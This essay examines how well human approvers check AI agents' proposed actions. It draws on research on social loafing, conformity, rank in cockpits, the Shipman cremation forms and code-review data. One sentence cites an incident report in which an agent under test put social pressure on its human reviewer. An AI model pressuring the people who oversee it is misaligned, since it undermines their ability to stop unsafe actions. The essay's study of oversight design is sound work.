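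This takes a little more work than sending the colleague only what the engineer has approved. With the figures above, the colleague would also have to review the 630 of 10,000 requests that the engineer would refuse. But the two can work at the same time, so the agent may wait no longer than before.

The two approvers would disagree on 1,015 of the 10,000 requests. Of those, 84 would be bad, or about 1 in 12, compared with about 1 in 490 of the requests both approved. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to review a request more closely, even when it isn't enough to refuse it. A second approver who knew the first decision and quietly went along with it would have hidden many of these disagreements.

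Discussing the verdicts afterwards can still undo the benefit of reaching them separately. In Schikora's bribery experiment, officials who first voted no often gave way after seeing their partner's vote. Honest colleagues have less reason to give in, but they may still do so to be agreeable or get back to work. The software should therefore keep the first verdicts in the log, and a "no" should become a "yes" only when somebody produces a fact that answers the objection. If the colleague refused because of the 4,300 rows, "I've checked it" would not be enough, but a list showing that the extra 4,000 were duplicates would be. If the two still disagree, a third person can decide, as in English breast screening, preferably reviewing the request before reading either verdict.

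Only the verdict needs to stay hidden at first. The engineer can still tell her colleague how many accounts she expects the command to delete and share her doubts. If she writes that she isn't sure every real customer has a login date, he will know to check that first, without learning whether she approved.

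## Do people check less carefully when someone else is checking too?

Software can hide the engineer's verdict from her colleague, but each still knows someone else is checking the same command. If that makes both less careful, the company gets two weak checks instead of one good one.

### When people hold back

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task because others share responsibility for it. *Making better decisions in groups* retells the classic example, in which people pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone, and the drop grows with the size of the group. People can also pay less attention in groups. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

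Karau and Williams (1993) explain loafing by supposing that people work on a shared task only as hard as they expect their own effort to matter. On this account, people hold back most when nobody can tell their contribution from anyone else's, when they think their partner is reliable, and when they seem to be duplicating the partner's work. A second approver is often in this position, because he reads the same line as a colleague he respects, and the log records both names but not how carefully either of them looked. Cymek adds that loafing is more likely on simple tasks than on difficult ones, where people expect a partner to need help. Approvers may therefore be more likely to loaf when checking a one-line command, because it looks simple.

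People can also work harder to make up for a weak partner, which psychologists call social compensation. A second approver might read more carefully if the first approver joined last week. But he has to know that his partner is weak, and second approvers rarely know this.

### Pairs watching a machine

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin measured loafing in a chemical-plant simulation like the one Cymek and Manzey used in 2022. One of the volunteers' three jobs was to monitor an automatic system that diagnosed a reaction chamber's state and proposed a response. They could click to see the raw readings behind each diagnosis, or do nothing and let it pass. An approver has much the same choice when an AI agent reports its findings and proposes an action.

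*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes an experiment in which 36 people each saw 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes. Those who worked alone fully checked 112 on average. Those who believed that a partner at the next desk was checking the same diagnoses, and that only the pair's joint result would count, fully checked 85. Between them, the two members of a pair covered 125 different diagnoses on average, 13 more than one person working alone, but this difference was not statistically significant. Pairs covered clearly more in the first few minutes, but then people working alone began to check more and people in pairs slightly less.

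If two people had each checked at the solo rate and chosen diagnoses independently, they would have covered about 137. At the lower rate, independent choices would have covered about 119, slightly fewer than the pairs did, so the partners don't seem to have skipped the same diagnoses. They lost most of the benefit because each partner checked less. A company that looked only for correlation between its two approvers would have missed this.

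The automation never failed in that experiment, so the results show how often people checked but not how many failures they would have found. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. People who shared the monitoring but expected individual feedback afterwards did about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. An earlier study of 46 people doing a similar task, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel's *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), also found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing.

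A 25% drop in each person's catch rate cancels more of the benefit of a second check when people are already good at checking alone. If one person would catch 70% of bad actions alone, each member of a pair catches 52.5% after the drop. Together they catch about 77% if their misses are independent, instead of the 91% they would catch without the drop. If one person would catch 90% alone, each member catches 67.5% and the pair about 89%, slightly fewer than one person working alone.

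The feedback result is also evidence about the cause. The prospect of feedback changed whether anybody would know who had done the checking, but it didn't make a check any more useful to the simulated plant, since a partner was still there to catch what the other missed. A log with two names doesn't show who did the checking. For the same effect, an approver would need to know that somebody will later tell him which bad actions he personally let through.

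In an experiment that Skitka reported to NASA, and that also appeared as *Automation bias and errors* (2000), 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 alone and the rest in pairs of pilot and co-pilot. An automated aid announced events and told them how to respond. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, although the students knew that their gauges and map were always right. On average they missed 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number.

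Loafing may not explain this. Skitka did not measure how often each person looked at the gauges, and the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Among the attempts to fix the problem, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect, and neither did telling the students beforehand that they must verify. Students who learned about the two kinds of error in training followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many events. A reminder on an approval screen to check carefully is therefore unlikely to help much.

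### Checking after a robot

The partner can be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 students look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks where it had supposedly found defects. Every defect in the first three-quarters of the images was marked correctly, but five of the last 24 defects had no mark.

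Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Yet the two groups spent about as long on each image, uncovered about as much of it, and gave similar ratings of their own effort and responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot moved the mouse over the board but gave less thought to what it uncovered. If approvers do the same, a company can't detect loafing by recording how long each approver keeps a request open.

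The evidence for the drop is not strong. It rests on five defects, and the published p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test; a two-sided test of the same statistic gives about 0.07. The students also signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, so the groups may have differed from the start. In Brewer Gillham's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (2023), Onnasch expects much larger losses in long routine shifts with little feedback, but the experiment lasted only 90 minutes, and Cymek calls for tests of skilled workers in real workplaces.

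A good first check can improve the overall result even if it makes the second person worse at catching its mistakes. The robot marked 94.8% of all the defects, so even with the drop, if the student finds 66% of the rest, the two together find about 98%. Students working alone found about 80%. Skitka saw a similar trade-off in another flight experiment. Students with the automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18. But across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 and those without it to 84.

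### When checking less makes sense

Some of the reduction is a reasonable response to the first approval. Suppose 1% of an agent's proposed actions are bad, and the engineer catches 70% of those and wrongly refuses 5% of the acceptable ones. Out of 10,000 actions, she passes on 30 bad ones and 9,405 good ones, so about 1 in 314 actions that reach her colleague is bad. If he reviews 20 a day, he will see a bad one about every three working weeks. At the same pace, he has less than a third as many bad actions to find per hour as she does.

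People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In the best-known result, from Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. The title of a 60-person study by Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributes the effect mainly to mind wandering. Adding a second person may not solve this. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one improved detection of rare targets. That remedy, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also raised false alarms.

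Sending every request to both approvers at once would ease this problem only a little, because bad actions would still be rare. The colleague would see 1 bad action in 100 instead of 1 in 314.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model of how long a checker should spend. Let q be the chance that an item is bad, κ the average number of minutes it takes to find a problem that is there, R the minutes needed to repair a problem once found, and c the minutes that an undetected one costs later. The chance of finding a problem within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). The checking time that keeps the expected total cost lowest is then

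V* = κ · ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If q is below the threshold q†, checking takes more time than it saves, so the best checking time is zero. Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes (ten hours), which puts the threshold at 0.85%. The engineer, who faces 1% bad actions, should therefore spend about 50 seconds checking each action, while her colleague, who faces 0.32%, should not check at all.

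The second approver's check becomes worthwhile once an undetected mistake would lose the company more than about 26 hours of work. If it would lose 1,000 hours, as the loss of 4,000 customers easily might, he should spend about 18 minutes on each action, only six fewer than if nobody had checked before him. The first approval therefore justifies a much smaller cut in effort for the actions that most need a second approval. These figures include losses across the whole company, however, and an approver who won't have to repair the damage himself has less reason to spend the 18 minutes.

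Misjudging the first approver can also be harmful. Suppose the colleague believes that the engineer misses 3% of bad actions when she really misses 30%. In the 1,000-hour case, he saves about 12 minutes of checking per action, but the expected time lost to the mistakes he lets through rises by much more, for a net loss of about 33 minutes. If he instead overestimated her miss rate tenfold, the net loss would be about 7 minutes. When he is unsure how good she is, he should therefore assume she is worse than she seems.

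Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, not people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs of nine figures each, and 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer looked up every figure and caught every error. When the prompt said 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. Telling it to treat the claimed record as unverified barely helped, much like the "Verify" label in the flight simulator. But the prompt also stated the cost of a lookup and of a missed error, so the reviewer may have just used those costs to calculate how much to check. Tired people with other work may behave quite differently.

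### Can an extra safeguard make a system less safe?

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises Sagan's three reasons. One cause can defeat every safeguard at once, as the shared screen did at Bybit. People shirk when they know that others are checking. People who feel safer take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation. Norman adds that dedicated workers get around any safeguard that slows them down. For example, two busy engineers might agree to approve each other's requests unread.

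Norman's example of shirking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and he suspects they missed the mistake partly because there were so many of them. A shared source of error would explain the oversight equally well.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data show how strong the effect is, and that the conclusion depends on the form one assumes. Bunn tried versions in which each new guard leaves the others with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. If the guards' failures are otherwise independent, the three versions give these results for the whole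 force:

| Guards | Each addition takes off 15 points | Each addition leaves 85% | Each addition leaves 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a second guard helps in every column, including Sagan's. The model's argument about shirking is a much stronger reason not to add a fourth or fifth approver than not to add a second.

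The experiments mostly agree. Pairs found more than single checkers in Cymek's blind and primed experiments, and also when people expected individual feedback. At worst, the Berlin pairs did no better than one person. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security system as it gained guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can't show how strong either effect is in a real organisation.

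None of the laboratory experiments could detect overcompensation, because the researchers set the number of errors. In a company, the engineer might let her agent attempt riskier changes because she knows a colleague will look at them. If one approver misses 30% of bad actions and two independent approvers miss 9%, the number of bad proposals would have to more than triple before the company was worse off than with one approver. If loafing raises the pair's miss rate to 23%, an increase of about 30% would be enough.

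## Can the second approver refuse when rank or colleagues push for a yes?

A second approver can fail by loafing and not looking hard enough to find the problem, or by finding it and saying yes anyway. Suppose the colleague has counted the 4,300 rows and thinks the number is wrong. The engineer, who leads his team, has already endorsed the command in the chat and the release is waiting, so the colleague approves.

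To stop a bad action, he has to notice a problem and then refuse, so his conditional catch rate is a product:

conditional catch rate = n × s

Here n is the share of the first approver's misses that the second approver notices, and s is the share of those he then refuses. If he notices 70% of her misses but refuses only half of those, he stops 35% of her misses. A correlation of 0.5 caused the same loss in the earlier example. Training him to read commands better would raise n but not s.

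Rank, reluctance to obstruct a colleague, and urgency can each lower s. They often occur together, as they do here, but they work differently and need different remedies.

### Lines on a card

The psychologist Solomon Asch came close to measuring s on its own in the 1950s, because almost everyone in his experiments could see the right answer. He showed groups of male students a line and asked which of three other lines matched its length. All but one member of each group worked for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 real subjects went along with the wrong answer about 37% of the time, though roughly a quarter never did. Some said afterwards that they had begun to doubt their own eyes, and others said they had known the group was wrong but had not wanted to stand out.

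When one other person gave the correct answer, subjects followed the majority only about a quarter as often. Even a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer helped, so part of the benefit came from breaking the unanimity. When subjects wrote their answers privately after hearing the others, the error rate fell to about one in eight.

Asch's percentages don't carry over to approvals. A second approver usually faces one person who disagrees, and Asch found that a single opponent had almost no effect. Subjects gave wrong answers about 14% of the time against two opponents and about 32% against three. But they were judging the lengths of lines, which they could plainly see, among people with no power over them. An approver who doubts a database command is much less sure of being right, and may have to contradict the person who writes the approver's appraisal.

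The effect of an ally seems more likely to carry over, particularly if several people in the chat have already endorsed the command. Before he answers, the colleague could ask another engineer what she thinks of the 4,300 rows. If she also finds the number odd, it becomes much easier for him to refuse.

### When the first approver is senior

A junior approver who refuses a senior colleague's request is claiming to have seen something that a more experienced person missed. If he is wrong, he looks foolish in front of someone who affects his career. Approving is safer for him because the senior colleague shares the blame if the action turns out badly.

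In an airline cockpit, one pilot flies while the other monitors and is supposed to speak up about errors. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the Board had found the crew at least partly responsible. The review identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to catch or challenge someone else's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers, who rank below captains, made 54 of them. In 53 cases, the Board considered the unchallenged error a cause of the accident. In one case, a first officer did not voice his concern in time as the plane ran out of fuel.

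The Board's counts also show which kinds of error went unchallenged:

| Type of error | Errors | Unchallenged | Share unchallenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the situation | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decisions | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Handling the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedures | 73 | 11 | 15% |

The Board suggests that a first officer can point out a skipped procedure, such as a switch left off, because nobody can dispute the correction. Questioning a decision may look like a challenge to the captain's authority, and it is harder to be sure that a decision is wrong. Of the 28 unchallenged decision errors, 20 were failures to act, such as not abandoning a bad approach to the runway. In these cases, a first officer can keep putting off a comment, hoping the captain is about to act.

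An approval request removes that last difficulty, because the software pauses until the approver answers. The difference between procedures and decisions probably still applies. "This looks risky to me" questions the engineer's judgment, while "the rule requires the row count to match the request, and it doesn't" cites a procedure, which is closer to pointing at a switch.

The NTSB study can't show how often rank silences people. NTSB could not tell whether a monitoring pilot had missed an error or had seen it and kept quiet, so its figures combine the two. It also studied only flights that ended badly, which leaves out every challenge that prevented an accident. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that job, so inexperience may explain some of the silence. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a clearer case from the 1994 crash in Charlotte, North Carolina,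 which killed 37 people. The captain gave an incorrect order just before the crash, and the first officer did not question it.

Interviews can reveal doubts that people never voiced. *Double checking medicines* (2008) draws on 991 reports of drug errors and interviews with 40 health professionals at a hospital in northern England. Thirty-four of the 40 talked at length about double checks, and deference to authority was one of four main themes. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a dose that a senior nurse has prepared. *The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety*, a review of earlier studies, reports that newly qualified nurses felt they had to go along with existing practices, some of them unsafe, for fear of "rocking the boat".

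A nurse who signs off on a senior colleague's dose is in much the same position as an engineer who approves a team leader's command, so this evidence fits approvals better than Asch's does. But interviews can't show how often nurses signed despite a doubt, and part of the review concerns reporting errors afterwards. The nurse's colleague is also standing next to her, while an engineer can refuse from his desk. That might be easier, unless the request came through a chat that the whole team reads.

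### The second signature on a cremation form

Colleagues of equal rank can also find it hard to refuse each other. A refusal makes work for a colleague and may seem to question her competence, and next week she may be approving the second approver's own requests. The second approver can avoid these problems by not looking for a reason to refuse.

Doctors in England and Wales were in this position for decades. Before a cremation, the doctor who had attended the patient gave the cause of death on Form B, and a second doctor, who could not be a relative or partner of the first, confirmed it on Form C. Form C existed partly to catch doctors hiding crimes, but it failed to catch Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients over 24 years. Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the public Shipman Inquiry, examined why in its report *Death Certification and the Investigation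 of Deaths by Coroners* (2003).

When somebody died outside hospital, the first doctor usually chose the second. Each earned a fee, £45.50 at the time of the report, and practices often signed each other's forms. Shipman took nearly all of his forms to one practice, and three of its doctors brought theirs to him. Smith concluded that a second doctor might be afraid to look at the medical records, because doing so could seem to question a friend's judgment or even honesty. A doctor who investigated closely might lose the next form, and its fee, to somebody less careful.

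Most of the second doctors do not seem to have hidden any doubts about Shipman. They trusted him, he gave them a full and plausible history, and a physical examination of the body would not have revealed the cause of death. Those who gave oral evidence admitted that they had never thought of themselves as "policing" their colleagues. The case is therefore stronger evidence about n than about s. When the first signer picks the second and asking questions is awkward, the second may never look for the facts that would make him doubt.

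Small differences in routine changed what doctors were willing to ask. One witness told the Shipman Inquiry that asking another family doctor for a patient's records would imply suspicion. At the hospice where he was medical director, staff left the records out for every second doctor, so nobody had to ask. Some crematoria required the second doctor to question at least one other person, such as a relative or a nurse. Doctors there complied in all but a few cases, while doctors elsewhere usually questioned only the first doctor. Those who routinely questioned families reported that it did not cause the distress many doctors had assumed it would, provided the family knew to expect a call.

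The crematorium that handled many of Shipman's victims had no such requirement. On the form for one victim, Maureen Ward, Shipman wrote that the warden of her housing was present when she died. If asked, the warden would have said that she was not there and that Ward had seemed well earlier that day. Smith thought Shipman would likely have killed fewer people if second doctors had been required to ask. Nobody can verify this, but her earlier investigation had found that he could control himself when he felt at risk of discovery.

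Two engineers who always approve each other's requests have a similar arrangement, without the fee. If the company requires a row count for every deletion, either engineer can ask for one without accusing the other. This should be easier than it would have been with Shipman, because an honest engineer has no reason to resist the question.

### When somebody is waiting

Urgency changes how harmful a refusal seems. Earlier, the second approver refused whenever the chance of a bad action was above 10%, because approving a bad action was nine times as bad as refusing a good one. If the engineer tells him that a delay will hold up a launch, he may decide that a wrong refusal is now three times as bad as before. Approving a bad action is then only three times as bad as a wrong refusal, and his threshold rises to 25%. If his own evidence puts the chance of a bad action at 22%, he now approves an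 action he would have refused before he heard about the launch.

Approving quickly can be sensible when customers can't reach a website, because an hour spent checking the repair does real damage. But if the person who wants the approval also sets the deadline, the approver has no way to check that it's real. The harm from waiting is also immediate and falls on a colleague the approver can name, while the harm from a bad command may never happen.

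The evidence on urgency is thinner than the evidence on rank. Of the 31 accident flights for which NTSB had this information, 17 had left late or were running behind schedule, but many ordinary flights also run late. Lack of time was another of the four themes in *Double checking medicines*. The doctors who gave final permission for cremations at Shipman's local crematorium also worked under time pressure, and the Shipman Inquiry thought this encouraged them to treat the job as clerical. None of these studies separates the effect of a colleague's impatience from the effect of having too little time.

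Many AI actions can wait, however. Test accounts that have sat in a database for years will do no harm if they stay another day. The colleague can ask what would happen if the company waited a day, and the engineer should have to answer before calling a request urgent.

Pressure can also come from the agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent under test that put social pressure on a human reviewer, who stopped it.

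### Should the senior person be the checker?

If juniors find it hard to refuse seniors, a company could have seniors check juniors' work. Amazon appeared to be planning this in March 2026, after its retail website had suffered four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of the checkout, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Fortune (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that executive Dave Treadwell had told staff in an email that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

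Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved such a tool and that none involved AI-written code. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a narrower denial, that juniors do not need a senior's approval for every AI-assisted change. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says Amazon did require two reviews of each change to 335 critical systems for 90 days. Amazon's denial and NDTV's report could both be true if the two-review rule applied whether or not an engineer had used AI.

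In the one incident that Amazon linked to an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer who had worked on the system for years might have known that the page was out of date. In the database example, an engineer who was at the company two years ago might remember the acquisition, while the colleague who joined in the spring could not. Senior engineers can also refuse more comfortably, so both n and s should be higher for them.

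Aviation offers some support for this arrangement. Captains and first officers commonly take turns flying, so the captain flies about half of ordinary flights. The NTSB found that the captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents it reviewed, and in 13 of the 15 that it thought least biased towards captains. If captains flew half of all such flights, they would be flying in at least 13 of 15 by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The Board still drew no conclusion, because it had too few accidents with the first officer flying to compare the two. It also cites a NASA simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying the plane, so a senior who isn't doing the work may have more attention left for judging it.

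That advantage disappears if the senior has too much to check. A senior who approves 10 changes a day for each of eight engineers, and spends 10 minutes on each change, needs more than 13 hours a day. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January, according to Roytburg, and many of those who left in October were middle managers, so the company would have had fewer experienced people to share the work.

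Juniors may also check less carefully because a senior will look afterwards, as the less experienced nurses did in Westbrook's trial. Suppose a junior misses 30% of bad actions and a senior independently misses 20%. Together they miss 6%. If the junior starts to miss 60% and the overloaded senior misses 50%, together they miss 30%, no better than the careful junior alone.

A rule that seniors check juniors also doesn't settle who checks the seniors. The database engineer leads her team. Alexey Grigorev, whose agent deleted his course platform's database, ran the company and would have outranked anyone he asked. After a separate outage, Amazon's cloud-computing arm announced "mandatory peer review for production access", but The Stack points out that it did not specify who counts as a peer. The best reviewer for a senior's request is probably an equal from another team. If no equal is available,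 a junior will have to review it and will need some protection.

### Making it easier to refuse

A company can have the junior approver decide first and hide each decision until both are in. The closest evidence comes from Asch's participants who answered privately, though nobody read their answers to the group afterwards. If the junior knows that the senior will soon see his name next to a "no", some of the pressure returns. Where several people could have reviewed the request, the software could tell the senior only that one of them refused. Hiding the decisions won't help if the senior has already announced her view in the chat.

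Letting the system assign the reviewer removes the trade in favours that Shipman relied on. The officials who designed the cremation forms had intended something similar, with a second doctor who held a prestigious public post and had the authority to disagree. But assignment isn't enough. Shipman did not choose the crematorium's medical referee, a third doctor who had to authorise each cremation. The Shipman Inquiry found that one referee, reading forms that rested on his account, approved the cremation of 176 of his patients, 107 of whom he had killed. An assigned reviewer also needs separate evidence and enough knowledge to understand it, so the company should draw from a pool of people who know the system.

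A refusal should also take effect without a justification. If the colleague must prove that the command is harmful before he can stop it, he will approve it when he only has a doubt. The evidence for this measure is indirect. Pilots challenged procedural errors, which left little to argue about, far more often than decisions. One objection is that unexplained refusals will increase false alarms and leave the engineer guessing what to fix. The one-line note that both approvers write about what they checked answers most of this objection, and a note as short as "I counted 4,300 rows" is enough to hold the command.

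Finally, the company has to protect people who refuse. Managers should not count refusals against anyone in an appraisal, and the engineer should not be able to withdraw the request and send it to someone more agreeable. The careful doctors who risked losing the cremation work show why this matters. No trial has measured how much this protection helps.

Telling staff once that they are free to refuse probably won't change much. American aviation regulators, drawing on their own research and NASA's, warned that the better attitudes pilots acquire in initial training tend to fade without regular practice. The NTSB suggested that the flying pilot sometimes make a deliberate error in the simulator so that the other pilot can challenge it. A team leader could similarly make a harmless request she knows is wrong and thank whoever refuses it.

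## What do studies of code review show about approving without reading?

A colleague who is free to refuse may still approve something he hasn't read. Code review is the best-documented setting for studying this, because software teams have long required one person to approve another's changes, and their tools record almost every step.

### From proposal to merge

Suppose a programmer wants to correct how a shop's website calculates postage. She edits her own copy of the code, then asks to add her edits to the team's shared version. GitHub calls this a pull request. A reviewer opens it and sees the "diff", which shows the lines she has removed and added. He can comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve. If he asks for changes, she uploads a new version and he looks again. Once she has the approvals her team requires, somebody merges the change, adding it to the shared code.

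In banking terms, the author of the code is the maker and the reviewer is the checker. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) points out that an author who requests a review already believes the code is ready. The reviewer, like a second approver, is therefore looking for mistakes that somebody has already missed.

Code review tools record who took each step and when. Open-source projects publish these records, so researchers can study far more approvals than they can in banks or hospitals.

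### Small, quick and mostly silent

The largest early study, Google's *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), analysed about 9 million changes that the company's programmers created between January 2014 and July 2016. The median change altered 24 lines, and the median review took less than four hours from start to finish. Earlier research had found medians of about 15 to 20 hours at AMD, Microsoft and Google's Chrome OS project. Fewer than a quarter of the changes had more than one reviewer, and most had no comments other than the approval.

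A reviewer who leaves few comments may still have reviewed the code well, because catching bugs was not Google's main reason for introducing code review. The early employee who introduced it wanted programmers to write code that others could understand. When Sadowski and colleagues surveyed 44 programmers about a recent change, only two said the reviewer's comments had found a bug.

McIntosh and colleagues tested whether weak review is associated with more defects later. They studied four releases of three open-source systems: Qt (a framework for building applications), VTK (3D graphics) and ITK (analysis of images such as medical scans). They counted the defects fixed in each component (a directory of code) in the six months after release.

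Recorded reviews gave limited protection against defects. In Qt 5.0.0, 90% of components had a review for every change, and those components made up 87% of the ones with later defects. After adjustment for size, earlier defects and other factors, components with a higher share of reviewed changes had significantly fewer defects in two of the four releases studied.

How people reviewed also seemed to matter. McIntosh and colleagues looked for signs of low participation in components where every change had been reviewed. Components with more undiscussed changes tended to have more defects in all three releases that had enough data. In one release, so did components with more changes approved only by their own author, and in another, those with more changes approved faster than 200 lines an hour. In the strongest case, the model predicted five extra defects in a typical component where at least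 84% of changes had only their own author's approval. That figure was rounded up, so it may be only a little more than four.

These are correlations, and neglected code might get both less discussion and more defects. Several Qt components that kept old programs working got almost no discussion, perhaps because the team had turned to newer features. The reviewer's knowledge may also matter. McIntosh's *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, a longer version of the research, reports a link between reviewers' expertise and later defects.

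### Why a fast approval proves little

At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer needs about seven minutes to read Google's median change of 24 lines. A reviewer who helped design the change or has read an earlier version may need even less. A quick approval without comments could mean that the reviewer read the change and found nothing wrong.

A slow approval is no more conclusive than a fast one. If a reviewer approves a 400-line change the next morning, the record shows a gap of many hours, but he may have looked at it for ten seconds. McIntosh and colleagues acknowledge that they had to use the time between upload and approval because reviewers don't record how long they spend reading.

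Google's review tool provides better evidence because it logs when a reviewer opens a change, views the diff and comments. From these logs, Sadowski and colleagues estimated that the median programmer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing. The median number of changes reviewed was four a week, which suggests about 40 minutes per change. This figure is rough because it divides one median by another, but it would be unlikely if reviewers usually approved changes without looking at them.

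Such logs can show that an approver never opened the file, but not that he understood it. In the circuit-board experiment described earlier, students who followed a robot seemed to search as thoroughly as the others but found fewer defects. Stronger evidence would be a test the approver ran himself, or a note about something the author's description didn't mention. The most direct evidence is whether he stops a change that someone else knows is wrong.

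### Does one reviewer's comment steer the next?

In most review tools, everyone can see a comment as soon as somebody writes it. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli tested whether seeing earlier comments directs later reviewers towards one kind of bug and away from others.

Spadini and colleagues recruited 85 developers online, 73% of whom had at least three years' professional experience. Each reviewed one of two short programs containing three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. At random, developers saw either no comments or a comment, attributed to an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers then counted how many developers found the other matching bug and how many found the unrelated one.

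In one program, the paired bugs were failures to check for a missing input, which reviewers don't usually look for. Reviewers usually do look for the kind of bug in the other program, where the code returned a wrong answer in an unusual case.

| Bug still to find | Saw the comment | Saw no comment |
|---|---|---|
| Second missing-value bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Unrelated bug in the same program | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
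| Second wrong-answer bug | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Unrelated bug in the same program | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The comment reminded reviewers to check for something they would otherwise have ignored. Spadini and colleagues had expected the comment to distract reviewers from the unrelated bug, but found no significant evidence that it did. They concluded that teams had no reason to start hiding comments.

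The data don't fully support that conclusion. Across the two programs, 63% of participants who saw a comment found the unrelated bug, compared with 71% of those who didn't. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 28 percentage points to a gain of about 11, so the comment could still have distracted participants substantially.

The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a reviewer sees an earlier approval. A comment that identifies a bug gives the next reviewer something to look for, while an approval suggests there is nothing to find. Spadini and colleagues describe an observational study by Thongtanunam and Hassan that comes closer. In two open-source systems, it found a link between how often reviewers voted the same way as earlier reviewers and how prone the change was to defects, though other factors had stronger links.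 The experiment therefore fits the arrangement suggested earlier, in which the engineer tells her colleague her doubts but not her verdict.

### When an agent writes the change

Coding agents now open pull requests themselves, and much of the research on how people review these pull requests uses a public dataset called AIDev. The dataset's selection from popular projects contains 33,596 agent-written pull requests from 2,807 repositories, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026).

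*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 pull requests from AI agents that maintainers had closed in projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, and found that 6,774 (61%) had been merged. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues note in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) that earlier research found that agents' pull requests were merged less often than people's. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from every agent it studied were merged faster on average than human ones. It suggests that agents may get smaller and better-defined tasks, so the speed doesn't necessarily come from careless review.

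Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked at who reviewed the AIDev pull requests. GitHub had no record of a review for 61.4% of them. Of those with a recorded review, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI tools and 10.1% only by people.

This sounds as if people had stopped reviewing agents' code, but the comparison with human code is less dramatic. Duma and colleagues also examined repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people. Combining their counts for human-only and mixed reviews gives the share with at least one human reviewer:

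| | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
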